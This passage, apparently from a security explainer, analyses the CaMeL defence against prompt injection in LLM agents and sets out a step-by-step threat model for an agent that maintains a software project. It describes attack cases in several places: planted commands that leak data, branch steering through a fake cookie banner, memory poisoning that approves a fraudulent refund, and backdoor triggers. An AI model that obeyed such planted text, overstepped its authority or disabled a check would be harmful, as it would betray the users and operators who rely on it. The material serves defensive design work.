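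CaMeL also runs the first four lines. At the fifth, the interpreter passes the label on `address` to the policy for sending email. The label shows that the address came from the notes, so the policy either blocks the call or requires the user's approval before the email is sent.

Bob's real address would have the same label, because it also comes from the notes. A policy that checked only where an address came from would therefore block the honest request too. To tell the two addresses apart, the policy needs more information, such as a list of known contacts or the document's permitted readers. If the document is already shared with Bob, the policy can allow sending it only to his address. If Bob is a new client, the system has to ask the user.

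### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central guarantee, control-flow integrity, as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on trusted information. In symbols,

plan = P(u, e)

tool calls = run(plan, d)

where u is the user's request, e is the tool descriptions and other trusted information, and d is the untrusted data that arrives while the program runs. An attacker who controls d can change values and can influence which of the plan's branches runs. But d has no place in the first formula, so the attacker can't add a call that the plan doesn't contain. This holds even if the quarantined model obeys every planted command, whereas defences inside the model only make obedience less likely.

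The guarantee offers little protection if the plan allows almost anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a paper on a competing design, reports tests in which a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool to call. With policies switched off, two attacks succeeded this way without violating the plan.

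The first formula also shows what CaMeL has to trust. If the user is the attacker, as in STAC, or clicks a link that fills in a hostile prompt, the attack arrives in u. A poisoned tool description arrives in e. A backdoor in the privileged model is harder to activate from outside, because that model never reads a stranger's issue, but a trigger in the user's request would still reach it.

The interpreter must also keep its labels accurate. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a flaw in which inserting an untrusted value into text made the value count as trusted. When a program fails, CaMeL lets the privileged model try again with the error messages, which can depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages but does not formally guarantee that no untrusted data gets through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to the choice of Python because features such as its error handling make the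 flow of information hard to analyse.

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, all running CaMeL without policies. The first two treated a command planted in the database as data. But the coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as if it came from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. To prevent this, the researchers pass data between agents through a separate channel, so that the receiving agent's planner receives only trusted instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the separate channel.

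### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). Two injections succeeded in the original tests. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment specified in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. The other was barely an attack, since the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing the text that the benchmark checks for.

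*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL's token overhead with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, the highest overhead of the defences compared.

Other researchers have since run CaMeL themselves and found a much larger loss of usefulness when its policies are on.

| Test | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
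| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking tasks, two models (*The LLMbda Calculus*) | 32 and 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 with both |
| Chat tasks, four models (*Language-Based Agent Control*) | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 |
| All tasks (*SecureClaw*) | not reported | 29 of 97 |

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) used models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, so old models don't explain the drop. The more likely reason is that a benchmark has no user to approve a doubtful call, so every call that a policy stops can become a failed task. The original 77% is close to the results with policies off, so it probably shows how CaMeL performs when policies rarely stop calls or a user approves the calls they stop.

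None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw* (2026) succeeded, and no completed attack on the banking tasks succeeded with policies on. But most of the banking attacks were easy for the design to stop, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that a sensible plan for the user's task would never include. With policies off, only two of 340 completed runs of these combinations led to a successful attack, both when the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely. Even in the other 47 combinations, which the researchers ran three times each, only three of 141 attacks on one model succeeded with policies off, and none on the other.

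On this evidence, policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a few attacks. This understates their usefulness, because AgentDojo's attackers mostly try to get the agent to do something new. When Choi and colleagues forged data instead, a quarter of the forgeries got past CaMeL without policies, and none got past its strict version.

Tests with newer attacks had similar results. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected AgentDojo attacks succeeded in any configuration, but newly generated ones succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. CaMeL's utility score was 27.5%. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. They succeeded less than 2% of the time against CaMeL, but it completed only 13.3% of the tasks when there was no attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) found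 CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

Better models may recover part of this loss. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Stronger models write better programs, but policies still block forbidden data flows, which may be why Opus 4.8 completed 16 of the 21 chat tasks with policies off and only six with them on.

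### Who writes the policies?

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who admires the design, says that requiring users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", because he finds it hard himself after two decades in application security. A company could write policies once for each tool and give its employees sensible defaults. But a rule strict enough to protect a payment tool will also block legitimate payments whose details come from an invoice.

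*The LLMbda Calculus* proposes letting the privileged model approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance, while it writes the program. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the program can allow the account number to come from that bill. An agent built this way completed 31 to 36 of the 48 banking runs, depending on the model, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were variants of the case where the user asks the agent to pay whatever a file says. This seems a good tradeoff. It makes a language model responsible for part of the policy again, but at least the attacker's text can't reach that model before it decides.

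### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. But when the maintainer asks the example agent to find out why a build fails, the next step depends on the contents of the issue and the test output. A program written beforehand could fetch the issue and run the tests, but it could hardly contain the repair.

One option is to plan one step at a time. Fides, a system developed at Microsoft, calls its planner again after each action but hides the untrusted content of the results. The planner can adapt to what has happened so far, but it still can't read the error message. Another option is to write a program with many branches, which works when the possible situations are predictable. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who say their designs deliberately prevent agents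 from solving arbitrary tasks. A company might reasonably use CaMeL for payments and email, and confine its coding agent to a sandbox.

### Approvals and false content

Each tool call that a policy refers to the user adds another approval request, and people learn to click through these requests, a fatigue that Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations. However, many agents already ask for approval before every command, while a system that labels where data came from can skip the request when all the arguments came from the user. When it does ask, it can use the interpreter's record to show, for example, that an address came from the meeting notes, instead of relying on the model's account.

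Labels don't protect against false content. In the Bob example, an attacker could change the document's name instead of the address. If Bob is allowed to read the substituted file, the policy would allow the email, and he would receive the wrong document. The attack in the Arena's email scenario would only partly fail. A program for listing urgent emails wouldn't include a step that marks any as read, but the planted text could still get the quarantined model to leave the deadline out of its summary. Defenders of the design reply, fairly, that judging whether content is true is outside its scope, but a user who mainly wants summaries would get little protection.

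### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. These agents normally look at the screen before every action, whereas CaMeL plans in advance, so the planner writes a program that anticipates what the screen might show. The program repeatedly queries a quarantined vision model about what is visible, checks the answer against an expected condition, such as "a cookie banner is open", and takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

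The researchers report keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The protected agent completed 62 of 109 tasks, where the 109 were apparently those an undefended Claude agent had solved. A task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109, or 28%. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can identify the successful one and the failures do no damage. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, a modest increase. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

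An attacker still can't add actions to such a program, but can mislead the vision model into choosing the wrong branch or place to click. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program contains a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Policies offer little help because "click at these coordinates" has no fixed meaning, unlike "send this file to this address". The researchers tried two defenses, checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the result, and found attacks that got past both.

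### Other systems and adoption

Several other systems track data in similar ways. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists Fides, NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry alongside CaMeL. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once both untrusted and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it starts. If a rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, their checker can reject a program that lacks the approval step and report to the planner what to repair.

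Fides has come closest to ordinary use. In May 2026, Microsoft released it as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads public issues, much like the one that looks after a software project. A planted command might cause the agent to read a file of secrets, but the file's contents are labeled "private", and the tool that posts public comments doesn't accept private data.

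Developers have to label each data source themselves, and the software treats anything they don't label as trusted. In Microsoft's sample code, a GitHub issue's text and its author's name share a single "untrusted" label. A policy therefore couldn't use GitHub's record of the author to confirm that a fix came from a maintainer, unless the developer labelled the author's name separately.

No widely used agent product seems to have adopted a design like CaMeL by late 2026. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by the security company Sophos, states that none of the mainstream harnesses had done so, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Sophos advises companies to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model and to limit the damage with sandboxes, restricted network access and credentials that the agent never sees.

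## Mapping the attack surface of one agent, step by step

Since few agents run inside a system like CaMeL, most engineers have to decide where to put sandboxes, allowlists and approvals. They do this with a threat model, which describes who could attack a system, by what route, and what would stop them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tracing the path from low-trust content to an action with consequences, then finding the boundary outside the model that limits the damage. The five steps below do this for the example agent that looks after a public software project. Here, the agent can also read the project's private build logs, and a second agent reviews its pull requests.

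### Step 1: list what shapes the agent's decisions

The engineer starts with an inventory:

- **Weights:** the base model, the adapter that someone added by fine-tuning, and the template that places the role tags.
- **Standing text:** the system prompt, the project's instruction files, any skills, and the descriptions of both the agent's own tools and the outside company's.
- **Text that arrives during work:** the request, issues and comments, web pages, project files, command output, tool results and notes from earlier sessions.
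- **Software:** the harness, the sandbox, the tool server and any packages the agent installs.

Each entry needs a publisher, a version and, for files, a hash. OpenAI recommends a bill of materials for the software, such as the one developed by the security non-profit OWASP. The engineer also has to list the text the agent reads, because it influences the agent as much as the software does.

An inventory can't name everything an agent will use. Shiqi Yang and colleagues point out that an agent picks documents and tools as it works, while an ordinary program's dependencies are fixed before it runs. Instead of trying to list every web page the agent might read, the engineer can write "any web page" next to the tool that fetches them.

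To find omissions from the list, the engineer can save the complete context from several real sessions and try to match each passage to an entry. Any passage without a match, such as a summary the harness inserted when the context grew too long, needs a new entry.

### Step 2: draw the flows and mark the trust boundaries

The engineer then draws a data-flow diagram, with boxes for people, programs and stored data, and arrows for the data moving between them. The engineer marks every arrow that crosses a trust boundary. For the example agent, these include the arrows from the issue tracker, the web and the outside tool server. The arrow from the notes also needs a mark, because the notes can contain text written by a stranger.

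The context should be a single box, because no check can separate its parts. The engineer assumes that any text entering the context can influence any tool call the model makes. This is pessimistic, since current models resist most planted commands, but the map then doesn't depend on a guess about how well the model will behave. Dehghantanha makes the same assumption, treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate. The arrow from the model to the harness therefore also gets a boundary, where the engineer can put a check.

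OpenAI suggests starting with separate components, such as credentials, the machine the agent runs on, and each tool. That makes the work manageable, but the parts of Copilot that EchoLeak exploited each looked reasonably safe on their own, so the engineer still has to join the components into one diagram.

### Step 3: ask the same questions about each flow

For every arrow into the agent, the engineer asks who can write to it, what the agent assumes about it, what authority a writer could borrow, how long the effect lasts and where someone could see it. The table gives the answers for the example agent. "All tools" means the shell, messages and pull requests.

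| Flow | Who can write | What the agent takes for granted | Authority to borrow | How long it lasts | Where it is visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Issues and comments | Anyone with an account | The named author wrote the text | All tools | The session, or longer if saved | Issue tracker, saved context |
| 2. Web pages | Any site owner | The page is about the user's problem | All tools | The session, or longer if saved | Saved context; the page may change |
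| 3. Project files and command output | Contributors, authors of dependencies | Output describes what really happened | All tools | Until someone changes the file | Version history, command log |
| 4. Notes | The agent, and anyone whose text it has read | Someone checked the claim earlier | All tools | Until someone deletes every copy | Notes, if entries keep their sources |
| 5. Outside tool descriptions | The tool company or an intruder | The operator approved the text | All tools, without a call to the tool | Every session until removal | Stored copies of descriptions |
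| 6. Outside tool results | The company, and third parties it quotes | Each field holds what its name suggests | All tools | The session, or longer if saved | Tool log |
| 7. Installed packages | Whoever owns the name | The name belongs to the right project | The shell's permissions | Until removal and cleanup | Lock file, installation log |
| 8. The request | The maintainer, or someone using the account | The maintainer wants this done | All tools | The session; deletions may be permanent | Chat log |
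| 9. Pull requests to the reviewing agent | The first agent, and anyone it copied from | The first agent's claims are its own | The reviewer's power to approve | Until someone reverts the change | Pull request history |
| 10. Weights and adapter | Their publishers, and authors of training data | Nothing to check at run time | All tools | Until replacement | Hashes and test results only |

The authority column should list everything the agent can do, even if the task doesn't need it. OpenAI describes an example agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, so it can renew the subscription, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. Any authority the task doesn't need is a candidate for removal.

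How long an attack lasts is easy to underestimate. Dehghantanha's survey lists access tokens among the places where an attack can persist. If an attacker has copied a key from the build machine, clearing the agent's notes won't stop them from using it.

An effect may also be visible only to someone who compares two logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that reads a receipt containing a hidden instruction to approve a certain user's refunds without verification. The agent saves the instruction to memory and, six weeks later, approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs show only a routine ticket and a later routine refund. To connect them, an investigator would need a record of which memory the agent used and which document it came from.

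### How to record training

Row 10 fits badly into a data-flow diagram because the diagram shows data moving while the system runs, but the weights arrived earlier and affect every output. An arrow from the adapter's publisher to the model would be accurate, but it would carry no messages that a filter could inspect. Chu notes that memory logs don't help either, because a backdoor in the weights never passes through the memory.

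The engineer can keep a separate sheet for the weights, listing their publishers and hashes, what the publishers disclosed about the training data, and any test results. The sheet should also list the learned assumptions the agent relies on, each with a check outside the model that would catch the error if the assumption were false. For example, a list of allowed packages can check the assumption that a plausible package name belongs to the right package, and GitHub's record of the author can check the assumption that a comment in a maintainer's format comes from a maintainer. An assumption with no check is a weakness to fix, even if nobody yet knows how to exploit it.

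A backdoor needs two entries, because the hidden behaviour and the trigger arrive separately. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 attacks and records where an attacker inserts something and what later activates it. In 13 of them, the attacker plants the behaviour in weights, an adapter or a template, where it stays inactive until a trigger arrives. For the example agent, the trigger could arrive through any of the other nine rows. The map already shows the paths from those rows to the agent's tools, so a backdoor adds no arrows. But the control at the end of each path has to work even when nothing in the text looks suspicious.

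### Step 4: trace and count the paths

We can now turn the map into a directed graph. Numbered nodes represent places where data can be, and arrows represent ways it can move. The graph below covers three of the agent's sources and three sinks.

| Node | What it stands for | Arrows lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Public issue (source) | 4 |
| 2 | Web page (source) | 4 |
| 3 | Outside tool description (source) | 4, 6 |
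| 4 | Context of today's session | 5, 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | Notes | 6 |
| 6 | Context of a later session | 7, 8, 9 |
| 7 | Shell command (sink) | none |
| 8 | Message (sink) | none |
| 9 | Pull request (sink) | none |

The agent reads the issue and the web page only in today's session, but it has the tool description in its context in both sessions, so node 3 has two arrows.

It is easiest to count the paths backwards. Let f(v) be the number of paths from node v to any sink. A sink counts as 1, and every other node gets the sum of the nodes its arrows lead to:

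f(6) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

f(5) = f(6) = 3

f(4) = f(5) + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6

f(1) = f(2) = f(4) = 6

f(3) = f(4) + f(6) = 9

The three sources together have 6 + 6 + 9 = 21 paths to a sink.

Suppose the engineer stops the agent from saving notes, which removes the arrow from 4 to 5. Then f(4) falls to 3, and the total falls to 3 + 3 + 6 = 12. But each of the three sources can still reach each of the three sinks, so all nine source–sink pairs remain. The change keeps issues and web pages out of later sessions but doesn't prevent any attacks in the current one.

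If the engineer keeps the notes and removes the messaging tool instead, 14 paths remain, two more than before, but only six pairs. The number of paths is therefore a poor measure of safety. It makes more sense to check first which pairs a change eliminates, and then how long the remaining paths last.

Real graphs also contain loops, because an agent reads what it wrote earlier. The engineer can remove a loop by drawing each session as a separate node, as above, but the number of paths then grows quickly. If notes from any session can reach every later one, a single issue has 3 paths to a sink with one session, 6 with two and 1,536 with ten, while the number of pairs stays at three.

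A graph can only show paths along arrows someone has drawn. In EchoLeak, the data leaked out when a browser loaded an image, which few people would have thought to draw as an action of the assistant. The saved contexts from step 1 show what goes into the agent. A log of every network connection from the agent's machine, and from any page that displays its answers, shows what goes out.

### Two quick tests

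*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) provides a test that an engineer can apply before doing this work. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, an attacker can trick it into sending the data out. On the graph, private data and untrusted content can both reach the same context, and an arrow leads from that context to the outside.

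The example agent fails the test because it has private build logs, public issues and a messaging tool. Removing the messaging tool wouldn't be enough, since the shell may be able to contact other servers and anyone can read a pull request in a public project. Willison describes a real case in which GitHub's MCP server had all three properties by itself, because it could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests.

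The test covers only theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. If the operator removed the logs and every key, the example agent would pass, but a planted issue could still get it to delete the project's files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the test to cover such damage. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

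- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. For the example agent, the rule leaves these options:

| Properties kept | How the agent would work | What the project loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | It reads issues and private logs, but a person approves every outgoing action | Speed |
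| A and C | It reads issues and acts freely, in a sandbox without private data or keys | Help with problems that only the logs explain |
| B and C | It reads the logs and acts freely, but sees only text from trusted authors | Bug reports from strangers |

Meta applies the last option to a hypothetical coding agent inside a company, using software to filter the agent's inputs by author. This filtering suits internal code better than a public project, where much of the agent's work is handling bug reports from strangers.

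The rule also misses some harms. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that A and C together aren't safe. Even in a sandbox with nothing to steal, the example agent could propose code with a hidden flaw, and if a reviewer missed it, everyone who installs the software would be at risk. An engineer could classify a widely used project as a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties, but the rule gives little help with that decision. Meta says the rule supplements other security principles.

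Notes cause a further problem because the rule applies to one session at a time. A planted claim can enter the notes in a session that reads issues and come back in a session that appears to have only B and C. The engineer has to count the notes as untrustworthy input if any earlier session read a stranger's text.

Meta also allows an agent to browse the web first and then permanently disable communication before it opens internal systems. But if the agent keeps notes between sessions, a planted instruction could make it copy private data into them, and a later session that can communicate again could send the data out.

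### Checking the map against published frameworks

The engineer can check the map for missing rows against published frameworks. NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US standards institute, covers attacks on machine learning in general, including attacks during training. OWASP publishes one list of ten risks for language models and another for agents. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. Chu's survey divides an agent into seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of servers and packages, and governance, which includes logs and accountability.

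| Framework | How it sorts attacks | What it helps to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition | By stage of the system's life, and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | Attacks during training, and who could carry them out |
| OWASP list for language models, 2025 edition | By kind of risk | Common weaknesses, such as excessive permissions |
| OWASP list for agents, 2026 edition | By kind of risk | Weaknesses in tools, memory and messages between agents |
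| MITRE ATLAS | By the attacker's aims and techniques | Realistic steps for a test attack |
| Chu's seven layers | By component, and by the delay before harm | Components without a control, and delayed attacks |

For the example agent, NIST's taxonomy would lead to row 10 of the table, and the OWASP list for agents would lead to rows 4 and 9. ATLAS is more useful once the map exists and someone has to plan an attack on the agent. None of these frameworks describes a particular agent, so they can't replace the graph. For the computers and networks the agent uses, the Frontier Model Forum points to ordinary standards, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

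Chu argues that attack labels can lead engineers to choose the wrong control. OWASP's "insecure plugin design", for instance, covers both a malicious email server that secretly copied messages to an outsider and a project file that got GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. The first calls for checking who supplies a tool, and the second for running the tools in a sandbox. The criticism is fair, but OWASP's 2025 list no longer uses that label.

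The layers are most useful when combined with Chu's four classes of delay. An attack may do harm at once, later in the same session, in a later session, or at a time unrelated to sessions, as with a backdoor. The engineer can place each row of the map in this grid of 28 cells and check whether any empty cell is missing an attack. For example, the cell for tools and later sessions might contain a script that a stranger persuaded the agent to install by filing an issue.

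### Which parts researchers have studied least

Chu placed 116 papers in the grid, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 entries. Only nine entries (6.3%) fell in the six cells that combine the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with the two longest delays. If the entries were spread evenly, these cells would have about 31.

The totals suggest that researchers have neglected the higher layers and the slower attacks separately, whereas Chu presents the combination as a gap in its own right. The top three layers have 38 entries across all delays, and the two longest delays have 39 across all layers. If layer and delay were unrelated, we would expect 38 × 39 / 144, or about ten, entries where they overlap, and the combination is no rarer than that. Chu also writes that this area contains the most severe threats, but counting papers can't establish severity. One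 person did all the sorting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Truong-Le and colleagues counted attacks instead of papers and included sources up to July 2026. They found 70 attacks on tools and 51 through skills and software supply chains, but only 18 that depend on communication between agents and 11 on an agent's planning. Both surveys therefore suggest that attacks between agents have received little study. They differ on the ecosystem layer, perhaps because research on skills and tool servers grew quickly or because the categories don't match. Neither survey measures how often attacks happen outside research.

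The evidence on defences is thinner. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source links a safeguard to an attack. In 382 of them, nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. In the other 278, they rated the protection strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. These figures are approximate too, because the two people who coded the sources often disagreed about the safeguards at first. Even so, an engineer clearly can't assume that a safeguard works just because it appears in the literature.

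### Step 5: give every remaining path a control and a test

Suppose the engineer has stopped the agent from saving notes, which leaves 12 paths. The table groups similar paths, and its controls cover all 12.

| Paths | Control | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue or web page to shell (2) | A sandbox without keys, and lists of permitted packages and servers | Try to reach an unlisted server or install an unlisted package |
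| Issue or web page to message (2) | A fixed list of recipients, and approval for any message sent after the agent has read private logs | Try to reach a stranger, then try to leak a log to a permitted recipient |
| Issue or web page to pull request (2) | Draft pull requests only, and a person who merges them | Try to get a flawed change past the reviewer, including with a forged author |
| Tool description to any sink, today or later (6) | The controls above, and a block on any description that changes | Change the description between sessions and during one |

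The sheet for the weights needs a test as well. The engineer can replace the model with a program that outputs whatever tool calls the tester chooses, and check whether the controls still work. This simulates the worst possible backdoor, and nobody has to guess the trigger. The controls in the first two rows should pass because they don't depend on the model's judgement. The test doesn't cover code that is only slightly insecure.

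The other tests should be adaptive, meaning that the tester knows how the control works and changes the attack after each result. According to Willison's summary of *The Attacker Moves Second*, a team of 500 people defeated all 12 defences. Most companies can't organise a competition of that size, but they can give one skilled tester several days and report how many attempts the tester made.

The standard for passing a test depends on the type of control. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a limit on network access, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier. If one attempt gets past a fixed list of servers, the list has a flaw that the engineer can find and fix. A classifier has a failure rate, so the tester needs many attempts to estimate it. Even if none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence).

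The tester should record both what the agent attempted and what happened. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may try both, but the attack fails because the project's rules block the changes and the agent has no permission to merge code. If such attempts become more common after an update, the engineer learns that the agent now relies more on these controls.

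Some attacks will succeed, so each path also needs a way to undo the damage. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 14 repair a compromised system and only two help with recovery in other ways, such as notifying the people affected. The engineer can rehearse recovery. If the agent later gets its notes back, a tester can plant a harmless false entry, wait until the agent has used it several times, and measure how long a colleague takes to find and remove every copy.

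### When to redraw the map

OpenAI recommends recording in advance which events require a new review. For the example agent, the list could look like this:

| Event | What to redo |
| --- | --- |
| A new tool or permission | Add its sinks to the graph, trace the new paths and test them |
| A changed tool description | Block the tool until someone has read the change, then repeat its tests |
| A new model version or adapter | Update the sheet for the weights and repeat every test, even if no arrow has changed |
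| A new kind of input, such as attachments | Add a source and trace its paths |
| A new harness or memory system | Save new contexts and match them to the inventory again |
| Another agent starts reading the output | Extend the graph to that agent's sinks |
| An incident or a failed test | Look for the arrow or assumption that the map lacked |

The harness can detect some of these events itself. At the start of each session, it can compare the hashes of the weights, tool descriptions and instruction files with those in the inventory, and refuse to run if any have changed without approval. It should check tool descriptions again every time they are fetched.

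Other changes happen outside the system. If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, an attacker can register it months later without changing any hash in the inventory. The engineer should therefore also schedule regular reviews, perhaps every three months.
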